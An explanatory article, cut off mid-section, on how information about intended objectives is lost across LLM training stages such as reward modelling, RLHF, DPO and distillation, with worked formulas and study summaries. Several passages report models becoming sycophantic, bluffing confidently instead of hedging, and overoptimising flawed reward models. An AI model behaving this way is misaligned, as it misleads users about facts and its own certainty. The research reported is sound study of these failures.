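# Information loss across chained training stages such as distillation and reward modelling

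## What a chain of training stages is and how it loses information

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a short word or part of one) in a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers train such a model in stages, and most stages after the first use something an earlier stage produced. The intended objective is what developers or users want the model to do, before anyone has turned it into data. Each stage trains on a proxy for this objective, which is a measurable stand-in such as a score or another model's answers. A hand-off occurs when one stage's output becomes the next stage's training signal, and every hand-off can lose some of the intended objective.

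The example used throughout is an assistant meant to answer factual questions correctly and to say when it is unsure. This aim is fairly simple to check. If the assistant gives 80% confidence to each answer in a batch, about 80% of them should be right. A model is calibrated if it passes this test at every level of confidence.

### The stages in order

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The next stage starts from the resulting weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), which hold broad knowledge and writing habits. A model at this point is called a base model, and it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied the right name and then continued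 with governors, senators and calendar entries.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate examples. Developers collect questions with good answers and continue the same next-token training on those alone. The model that goes on to the following stage answers in the right form, but it has also learned any mistakes in the examples.

Then people, or an AI judge, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. These preference labels train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model retrained to score any answer with a single number. In reinforcement learning, the model that produces the answers, called the policy, generates many of them, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The three steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental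 Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the popularity of the standard recipe to work from 2017. Many developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a maths answer or runs code against tests and passes on little more than whether the answer was right or wrong.

Distillation often comes last. A student model, usually smaller, learns to imitate a teacher, either from the teacher's finished answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. The student receives only the teacher's behaviour on the chosen prompts, without the labels or reasons behind that behaviour.

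### From labels to scores, and from scores to behaviour

Turning comparisons into a score takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

When the gap between two answers' rewards is 0, each is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the loss −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over the labels, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward leaves it unchanged. As a result, you can't tell from the labels alone whether the better of two answers is good.

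Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The average runs over answers that the policy itself writes. The reference model π₀ is the starting point; *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is typically the model from the imitation stage. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's answers, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and swapping π and π₀ would give a different number. The constant β sets the price of drift. For a fixed prompt the best possible policy has a closed form:

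π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

In words, the policy keeps the reference model's answers and reweights them, exponentially, by their scores.

### Counting what survives

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

summed over all pairs of values, with the bit as its unit. It is zero when X and Y are independent. It is one bit when Y settles a yes/no question X whose two answers were equally likely beforehand.

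The data processing inequality applies when Z depends on X only through Y. In that case I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), so processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If X is what people want, Y is the labels and Z is the reward model's scores, then the scores cannot contain more information about what people want than the labels do, however well the training goes.

Small errors at each stage can add up to a large loss of information. For example, a verdict with two equally likely values, such as whether the assistant should hedge on a given question, might pass through three hand-offs. Each hand-off copies it correctly 95% of the time and flips it otherwise, with independent errors. The last copy matches the original if no hand-off flipped it (85.7%) or if exactly two did and cancelled out (0.7%), so agreement falls to about 86%. Information falls faster because nobody knows which copies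 have flipped. One hand-off keeps 0.71 of the original bit, two keep 0.55, and three keep 0.43.

That calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose the labellers misjudge 5% of questions and the later stages copy those mistakes without adding any. Agreement then stays at 95%, which is higher than if each stage had added independent errors. But majority voting, the usual remedy, doesn't correct shared errors. A majority vote of three labellers, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, is right 99.3% of the time. If the labellers all have the same misconception, the vote is still right 95% of the time, however many labellers there are. Casper and colleagues list common misconceptions and cognitive biases among the things that degrade labels, and warn that annotators' mistakes can be correlated.

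Errors can also all go in the same direction. Suppose one question in ten calls for a hedged answer, and each of three hand-offs turns half of the remaining hedged answers into confident ones and changes nothing else. Each hand-off preserves at least 95% of its input answers. After all three, overall agreement with the original answers is 91%, which is higher than in the independent case, but seven out of every eight hedges have been lost.

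Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies the inequality to human feedback. A person's values shape a judgement, and the judgement becomes a label, so the label can carry no more information about the values than the step with the lower capacity can transmit. Cao combines this with Fano's inequality to derive a lower bound on the error. In the simplest case, where the target is one of M equally likely possibilities and the feedback carries C bits about it, a learner picks wrongly at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M of the time. With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits, that is half the time. The formula does not include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot bring the error below this bound. This holds only while C stays fixed. Repeated labels on the same question raise C if their errors are independent, as the majority vote shows, so the bound matters most where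 people tend to make the same errors.

### Dropped, distorted, added

Mutual information is a good measure of what a stage drops. A preference label drops a great deal because it records which answer won but not by how much or why. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that when unsure annotators must choose, their labels don't show their doubt. Pooling many people's labels drops more, since a single score cannot distinguish two firmly opposed camps from a crowd that does not care. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled labels cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. As stated, that claim is too strong, because under Bradley–Terry unanimity pushes two scores far apart and an even split pulls them together.

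A consistent distortion, by contrast, may lose no bits. A stage that flips every verdict preserves the full bit, since anyone who knew about the flip could undo it. But agreement with the original verdicts is zero, and a next stage that trains on the flipped verdicts without correcting them trains towards the opposite of what people meant. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model in several ways on the same maths problems, then tested whether its confidence before it began reasoning separated the problems it would solve from those it would fail. The original model scored 0.594, where 0.5 is chance. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.320, which means that it tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. Its confidence still carried information about which problems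 it would solve, since reversing the ranking would give a score of 0.68, better than any other version they tested.

Reward models and AI judges also introduce distortions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared both with human raters and found systematic differences. For example, the models favoured jargon and vague statements more than the raters did.

A stage may also add any amount of material unrelated to its source. The inequality allows this because it limits only what the output can reveal about the source. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found that their scores shifted with the order of the answer options and with how closely an answer resembled the writing style of particular language models. Annotators are unlikely to have meant to reward either. The line between added content and distortion is not sharp, but added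 content has to be removed, whereas a known distortion can sometimes be reversed.

### How optimisation enlarges a small error

The two formulas above show why a slight bias in the raters' labels often becomes a larger bias in the policy. For example, the reference model might produce two equally good answers equally often, one confident and one hedged, while raters choose the confident one 55% of the time. Bradley–Terry takes the logarithm of those odds to get a reward gap of ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20. The optimal policy divides this gap by β and exponentiates the result, which raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. The policy therefore gives the confident answer 55% of the time when β = 1, 88% when β = 0.1, and 98% when β = 0.05.

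Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the reference model's own answers. The effect shrinks towards zero when the reference model almost always behaves one way, because there is little left to reweight. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with extreme rewards can determine whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

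Their test case was sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each of many prompts containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then drew several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher on average and reduced it on the others. Optimisation thus amplified the existing bias in the reward, which on most of these prompts was towards the truth. The proofs assume unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Real training has neither, and it can also lead to overoptimisation, where true quality falls while the reward keeps rising.

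### What a later stage can recover

The inequality needs each stage to depend on the source only through the stage before it. Language models break that condition. The policy, the reward model and usually the student all start from pretrained weights, and pretraining text is full of evidence about what people want. Write K for what those weights hold. The limit on a later stage is then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y, K), the information in the labels and the weights together, and K can supply what the labels lost. (Nor does the inequality condemn the detour through a reward model, which can make a limited set of labels easier to learn from.)

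*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) shows how much K can contain. Its algorithm uses a pretrained model to label a dataset without outside help. It searches for a set of labels in which each is predictable from the others and which follows simple consistency rules, such as that if A beats B, then B cannot beat A. Fine-tuning on these labels matched fine-tuning on correct ones for checking maths solutions and spotting common misconceptions. For judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, it beat training on crowdsourced human labels, so those labels carried less information than the model already held.

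To test the method's limits, the same team invented a rater who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The algorithm did no better than chance, because a private taste like this isn't reflected in pretraining data and can only be conveyed through labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) then tested a range of such techniques on harder data, where some other feature stood out more than truth, the training set was unbalanced, or some questions had no definite answer. None performed reliably. These techniques may recover concepts that are widely shared and prominent in the data, but they are unreliable for others.

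### The assistant at each hand-off

For the assistant that should admit when it is unsure, the first stage, pretraining, provides information about how often the model will be wrong, even though no text records this. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question from models of many sizes, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly, without written reasoning, were nearly always well calibrated. The paper proposes that this happens because a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss with an easy adjustment, and pretraining usually makes such adjustments.

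A calibrated model can still be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model pretrained on error-free text will still make errors on facts that follow no pattern. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The later stages therefore start with a model that makes errors but whose probabilities reflect how likely it is to be wrong, which is the information it needs to hedge honestly.

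Imitation can harm calibration if the example answers never hedge, because the model then learns to sound confident on questions it cannot answer. On the whole, though, this stage does fairly little damage, because it uses the same kind of training loss as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related models and found that the base and imitation-trained versions were better calibrated than the one further trained on preferences. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 0.034 after imitation and 0.135 after reinforcement learning on the same data. However, the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and a further round slightly lowered its error, so the comparison is stronger evidence that imitation can repair calibration than that reinforcement learning damages it.

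When raters label answers, they may mistake confidence for quality. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that they do, and that they mark down answers that admit uncertainty. AI judges may lean the other way. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset of answers about images, rated by GPT-4V, and found 1.48 times as many hedges in the preferred answers as in rejected answers of similar length. Such labels could teach the assistant to hedge even when it is right, which is as much a failure as bluffing.

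The reward model adds a bias against hedged answers. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five of their reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

Replacing the reward model with an automatic check removes that bias but leaves another problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. A reward of the same form would give the policy a good deal of information about correctness but none about when to abstain.

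Distillation can teach a student model to express confidence that only the teacher had grounds for. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher also sees help such as a worked solution. The student learns to match the teacher's tokens, including its stated confidence, but must later answer without the help. In one run on science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 31% to 49% while its average stated confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.97. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because accuracy rose more, but the student was now almost certain of its answers even though about half of them were wrong.

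A teacher with no privileged view poses a milder version of the problem, since 95% confidence may suit the teacher's ability but not the student's. This mismatch can happen even without teacher hacking, in which a student moves closer to its teacher but further from the truth. For agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found no study of whether a student's confidence in finishing a task matches its success rate when the student takes the steps itself.

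## Choosing the stages and their order

A developer with a set of preference labels can train the policy on them directly, or can first train a reward model on them and then optimise the policy against its scores. The second route often produces the better policy, even though, by the data processing inequality, the extra stage cannot add information about what people want. The new answers that the policy writes during training cannot add any either, because the reward model that scores them learned only from the same labels and the same pretrained weights.

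### When the detour makes no difference

The direct route usually means direct preference optimisation (DPO). It takes the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x).

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from another. Developers can therefore put the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward and minimise, over the labels,

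−log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]).

The policy then doubles as its own reward model, and the chain has one hand-off fewer.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the direct and two-stage routes can lead to the same best policies, whichever answers the labels cover. The proof assumes that each training step finds its exact optimum and that reward models and policies are equally expressive, meaning that they can represent the same reward functions. The results match because both routes search for the reward function that makes the labels most probable under Bradley–Terry. The direct route writes that function as a policy from the start, while the two-stage route writes it as a score and converts it to a policy afterwards. If the objective includes a reference model, the theorem also requires that the network can represent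 the best of all possible policies.

### A controlled comparison

To see whether practice matches the theorem, the same team trained openly available Pythia models to summarise text, both offline and online. Both methods used the DPO loss, the same labels and the same starting model, which had already learned to summarise by imitation. The reward model was a copy of the starting model with one extra layer to output a score. In offline training, the policy learned from the labelled pairs. In online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the policy learned from the best and worst as a pair. GPT-4o then judged how often each policy's summaries beat human-written ones.

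| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online, from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online, from the offline policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training outperformed offline training at both model sizes. It also improved the smaller offline policy by almost ten points without any new human labels. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore fail in practice, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines five possible explanations before proposing its own.

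The paper rejects, on theoretical grounds, the idea that fresh answers are valuable in themselves, because the reward model that judges them learned from the old labels. It accepts that poor control of drift in offline training explains part of the gap between online and offline results. The KL penalty averages over the policy's own answers, and the labelled data may contain none like them. But drift does not seem to explain the whole gap, since the paper's online and offline runs used the same penalty, and earlier researchers who added an explicit KL term to DPO did not fully close the gap.

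Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%, which is evidence against the explanation that additional examples make the optimisation easier even when they are redundant. Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The team tested this with a much narrower dataset, in which the starting model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training still raised the offline policy's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

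The remaining explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies to unfamiliar answers. The experiments support this, but the reward models were already better on familiar answers. On held-out labels, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model reached a validation likelihood of 0.593, against 0.526 for the policy trained with DPO. This leaves unexplained why a network that outputs a score judges answers better than a policy that starts from the same weights and learns from the same labels.

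### Judging and producing

Swamy and colleagues keep the explanation that, for many tasks, judging is simpler to learn than producing. In a maze, for example, a model that judges routes only has to recognise those that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a model that produces a route has to know which way to turn at every cell. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a limited set of labels may be enough to find a simple reward function that fits. The second stage then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, whereas direct training has to search through all policies, including complicated ones that fit the labels by accident. They also prove that direct training would give the same result if it could be restricted to the same subset of policies, provided the network can represent them. The only practical way they know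 to do that is to train a reward model first.

On this account, the detour through a reward model works by adding the assumption that good behaviour follows a fairly simple standard. That assumption is not in the labels, and it can be wrong. For the assistant that should admit when it is unsure, "confident answers are better" is a simpler standard than "confidence should match accuracy", and it may fit most of the raters' labels nearly as well. A preference for simplicity would then help the reward model learn quickly but also push it towards the wrong rule.

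Some of the evidence comes from changing the size of the reward model. At picking the best of up to 25 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did about as well as one of the policy's own size. The team also designed two tasks in which judging a summary should be no easier than writing one, and predicted that online training would lose its advantage on them. On two-word summaries, online training raised the offline policy's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference that the models never see. The offline policy scored 0.354 and the online policy 0.352.

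Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. A two-word summary gives the policy far fewer ways to stray from what the labels cover, so the gap would also be smaller if poor control of drift were the cause. In the ROUGE-L test, the score depends on hidden text, so the reward model may have learned the score badly, and there would then be no reason to expect training against it to help.

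*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) makes a more direct objection, proving that a policy that doubles as a reward model can learn to recognise right answers without first learning to produce them. The policy can rank right answers above wrong ones after raising the probability of the right ones by no more than a constant factor, so if it used to solve a problem once in a million tries, it might still solve it only a few times in a million. The paper also describes training both policies and separate reward models to check Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point once and are easy to check but hard to find. It concludes that having to learn to produce answers does not explain why policies judge worse than separate reward models.

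If that is right, part of the explanation fails, but the case for a second stage may get stronger, because direct training could teach a policy to rank answers without teaching it to write them. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports results of this kind from experiments on public comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. As the DPO policy moved further from the reference model, measured in KL divergence, it became steadily more accurate at predicting held-out preferences, while its win rate against the reference model rose and then fell. In the two-stage run, reward and win rate rose together over the whole range of KL divergence tested.

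Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show theoretically in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that two-stage training, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the reward model, the policy or both cannot represent the truth. They also construct a case with a sparse true reward, where two-stage training needs far fewer labels than DPO to recover a good reward model. This independently supports the idea that two-stage training is worthwhile when the standard being learned is simple. The experiments on summaries are narrower evidence because they cover one kind of task and small models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

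### Information that a learner can use

Mutual information makes the detour look pointless because it takes no account of how hard a signal is to decode. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that does. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all the models that a certain network can represent. The usable information that X carries about Y is

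I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ p(Y) that any predictor in the family V can reach when given X, and ∅ means that the predictor is given no input. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information.

For example, let X be two fair coin flips and let Y record whether they match. The flips determine Y, so the mutual information is one bit. If V is restricted to logistic regression, which predicts Y from a weighted sum of the flips, no choice of weights predicts Y better than guessing without seeing the flips, so the usable information is zero. An earlier stage that replaces the two flips with a single symbol for "match" or "no match" raises the usable information to one bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

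This does not violate the data processing inequality, which is a theorem about mutual information, though Xu and colleagues describe it as a violation. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

A reward model plausibly does the same for labels. A label records which of two existing summaries won, but training the policy requires an estimate of how good a new summary is, which a score provides directly. The higher validation likelihood of the separate reward models is consistent with the idea that a network can extract more from the same labels when it outputs a single score. However, a score can be easy to use and still measure something other than the quality of the summary.

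*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops the idea for learners with limited computing time. It defines epiplexity as the amount of structure such a learner can pick up from data, excluding content that only looks random to it, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator. The paper identifies three claims of information theory that seem to conflict with how models train, and two of them apply to training in stages. One is that deterministic processing cannot add information, which is also the puzzle of the reward model. The other is that the total information in a dataset does not depend on the order in which a learner sees it. In real training the order matters a good deal, because each stage changes the weights that the next one starts from.

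### Aligning before distilling

Many developers distil a large model into a small one and then train the small one on preferences, since this takes less compute. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues for doing the preference training first. Distillation tends to keep a teacher's common behaviours and drop its rare ones. The student then becomes the reference model for preference training, which can only reweight what that model already does.

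The formula for the best policy shows how severe this can be. If an honest hedge earns a reward 5 points higher than a bluff and β is 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of hedging by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model hedges once in 100 answers, the policy will hedge more than 99% of the time. If distillation has cut that rate to once in a million, the policy will hedge only about 2% of the time with the same reward. Training may not reach even 2%, because 10,000 sampled answers would have only about a 1% chance of including a single hedge for the reward model to score.

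Cha and Cho call these problems a learning trap and a sampling trap. They claim that DPO suffers from the learning trap too, because a large gap in the reference model's probabilities makes the gradient vanish. That argument does not hold at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, so the two log-ratios in the DPO formula cancel and the gradient is at half its maximum. The gradient vanishes only after the policy has moved a long way towards the preferred answer. The sampling trap does apply to DPO whenever the labelled answers come from the narrow model.

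They tested the theory on a toy problem in which they could count the behaviours. The true distribution was a mixture of eight Gaussian clusters in a plane. A broad model had six clusters, and a student distilled from it had three or four. The reward was highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. One pipeline distilled the student and then trained it on this reward. The other trained the broad model on the reward and then distilled it, so both ended with a model of the same size. Over 20 random seeds and a range of penalties, training before distilling gave higher reward and more samples near the target in nearly all settings. The result held for DPO and for two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and longer training did not fix the other pipeline's shortfall. With strong penalties, the student trained after distillation sometimes covered more of the true distribution, but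 only by spreading its probability widely and missing the target.

Cha and Cho followed the same plan in their language-model experiment, using SmolLM2, a family of small open models. They treated the 1.7-billion-parameter model as the ground truth, trained a 360-million-parameter model on its output, and distilled that into a 135-million-parameter model. The reward measured how probable a text was under a separate target model. With PPO, aligning before distilling gave better results than aligning afterwards on reward, closeness to the target and coverage. With DPO, it gave better results on the first two and marginally worse coverage. These results are averages over three seeds.

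This experiment supports the theory less strongly than the toy problem does. The target model was itself a student of the 360-million-parameter model, distilled to concentrate on that model's most probable text. The experiment therefore rewarded typical behaviour, whereas the theory is about rare behaviour. The winning pipeline also did its preference training on a model more than twice as large, so size and breadth changed together. Every text began from the prompt "The", and the reward was free of the errors that real reward models always have.

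Some evidence from a production model supports the same conclusion. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on small models, compares two versions of a larger model as teachers for the student's imitation stage. It finds that the version trained on preferences is a better teacher than the one trained only by imitation. The comparison does not include a student aligned after distillation.

### What later training overwrites

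Training stages other than distillation can also undo earlier work. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes training after pretraining as a long pipeline in which each round of updates may erode what earlier rounds established. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked this erosion by testing a model on four skills after each stage of training. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open base model, first on maths, then on web-style search, then on e-commerce tasks with up to fifteen software tools, and finally on following instructions. They also tried several ways to repair the final model and trained four specialist models, each on a single skill.

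| Model | Maths | Search | E-commerce | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After maths | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After e-commerce | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instructions (final) | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Final, then distilled from all four stages | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Final, then imitating the specialists | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
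| Average of the four stages' weights | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Shared model with one add-on per skill | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |
| Specialist in each skill | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |

Search training lowered the model's maths score only slightly, but e-commerce training lowered both the maths and search scores almost to the base model's level. The last stage then more than doubled the search score, although it included no search training. Much of the search skill must still have been in the weights, so a low score after one stage does not prove that the stage erased earlier learning. When the team ran later versions of the model on text written by the maths-trained version, their next-token predictions matched that version's almost everywhere its confidence had been high, and most of the mismatches were where its confidence had been low.

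Among the methods that repair a single set of weights, on-policy distillation from several teachers restored the lost skills most evenly. The final model attempts all four kinds of task, and the checkpoint saved after the relevant stage scores each token the model writes. This recovered most of the lost performance in maths and all of it in search, but slightly reduced performance in e-commerce. Training the model to imitate the teachers' answers recovered slightly more in maths and search but lost more than 30 points on instruction following.

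Wang and colleagues got their best results by keeping the skills separate. They gave a shared model a small add-on for each skill, trained the add-ons with reinforcement learning, and used software to choose between them based on the tools and instructions the model was given. Nobody has tested this scheme on tasks that mix the skills. Their experiments also covered only one order of stages and one model, so the results show how much a later stage can overwrite but not which order would overwrite least. The experiments measured skills, and later stages might affect an assistant's honesty differently.

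Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, come closer to addressing that question. They took four alignment-trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on maths or programming, using either imitation of worked answers or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal of harmful requests. Imitation moved the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. Of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour, a statistical test with a five-point margin classed 18 as shifted after imitation and 3 after reinforcement learning.

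This kind of drift can help as well as harm. After imitation, 28 of the 60 scores had improved and 30 had worsened. But nobody chose these changes, and the largest was a fall of 26 points. After reinforcement learning, Llama 3.1 8B became more willing to answer on a test of fabrication, and its hallucination rate rose sharply. Of the three shifts at that stage, this one matters most for the assistant that should admit when it is unsure. A right-or-wrong reward gives no credit for declining to answer.

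Adding a KL penalty to imitation reduced the drift. In two of the models, average drift fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 3.80 at a strength of 0.1 and 2.29 at 0.5. But the penalty pulls every behaviour back towards the starting model, so it also removed some improvements. Stopping early could not replace the penalty, because much of the drift had often appeared by the time the model had learned the task.

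### Whether to add a stage, and where

For preference training, the choice between one stage and two depends partly on how far the policy has to move. At comparable small KL divergences, *Ultra-DPO* found higher win rates for direct training, so it is a reasonable choice for a light adjustment. A larger change in behaviour favours a reward model and online training. Model size also matters. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer code and found that online training beat offline DPO by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 at 14 billion. Its online training brought in new information by scoring new answers against the ground truth, so the gap may be different with a learned reward model.

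A stage may also be worth including because it prepares the model for the next one. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) studied models that reason about images. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning barely returned the 8-billion-parameter model to its performance before either stage. Adding a round of on-policy distillation between the two raised the final average by 6.0 points, and by 4.4 in a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy immediately after the extra round was about the same as before it, so a developer who judged each stage only by its own score would have dropped it.

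Similarly, *Ring-lite* (2025) reports that, when moving from distillation to reinforcement learning, choosing checkpoints by entropy, a measure of how varied the model's next-token choices are, gave a better balance between performance and compute than choosing them by validation score. This fits Cha and Cho's argument, because reinforcement learning needs a range of answers to choose from. It also means that distilling first can work if the student's outputs stay varied enough. When a wanted behaviour is rare, it is safer to align the larger model before distilling it and then check the student, which may still lose some of the teacher's safety training.

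The results on drift favour doing heavy imitation early and using reinforcement learning or a KL penalty for later task training. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 roughly follows this order. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers first trained it on filtered answers from specialist models, then ran a light round of reinforcement learning on safety, needless refusals and style, mixing in some science and coding problems to preserve its reasoning. Wang and colleagues also report that GLM-5's developers used on-policy distillation as a final step to repair regressions, while DeepSeek-V4's used it as the main way to combine separately trained specialists. Training specialists in parallel removes most of the need to choose an order, but it makes the final model depend on one large distillation stage.

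## Collecting preference labels and fitting the reward model

Preference training begins with a rater comparing two answers. The resulting label records which answer the rater preferred but omits the strength of the preference, the reason for it, and the rater's identity. When the reward model is fitted, this missing information has to be inferred from other sources.

### What a comparison leaves out

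Repeated comparisons can recover some of the preference strength that a single label omits, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of someone's preference can be calculated from how often they pick A over B. This works for one person, or for people with the same tastes. But developers usually pool labels from people whose tastes differ, so A's win rate depends on both how many people prefer it and how much they care.

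Suppose 60% of users prefer A by 2 units of utility and the other 40% prefer B by 10. If each user chooses according to Bradley–Terry, a randomly chosen user picks A with probability

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−10) ≈ 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.53.

Yet B is better on average by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 units. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of 0.53 more precise. A reward model fitted to these labels would score A about 0.11 higher than B. A policy that started evenly split between A and B would, by the formula for the best policy, choose A 76% of the time at β = 0.1 and 91% at β = 0.05.

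The labels mislead because σ flattens out for large gaps, so the data barely distinguish a mild objection from a severe one. If the minority preferred B by 3 units instead of 10, the two answers would be equally good on average, but the pooled probability would only rise from 0.53 to 0.55.

A preference label also leaves out the rater's reasons. If a rater prefers an answer that is correct, confident and long, the label credits all three features equally. Only other comparisons, in which these features vary separately, can show which one mattered. For the assistant that should admit when it is unsure, the dataset would need hedged answers that are right as well as confident answers that are wrong.

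### The cost of pooling people who differ

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much average utility users can lose when their preferences are pooled. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any permitted policy could give users, divided by the average utility the method's policy gives them, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, while a distortion of 5 means users might get only a fifth of it.

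In their model, each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and picks x over y with probability σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))). The constant s sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

That is about 1.3 when s = 2 and 5 when s = 10, even with unlimited users.

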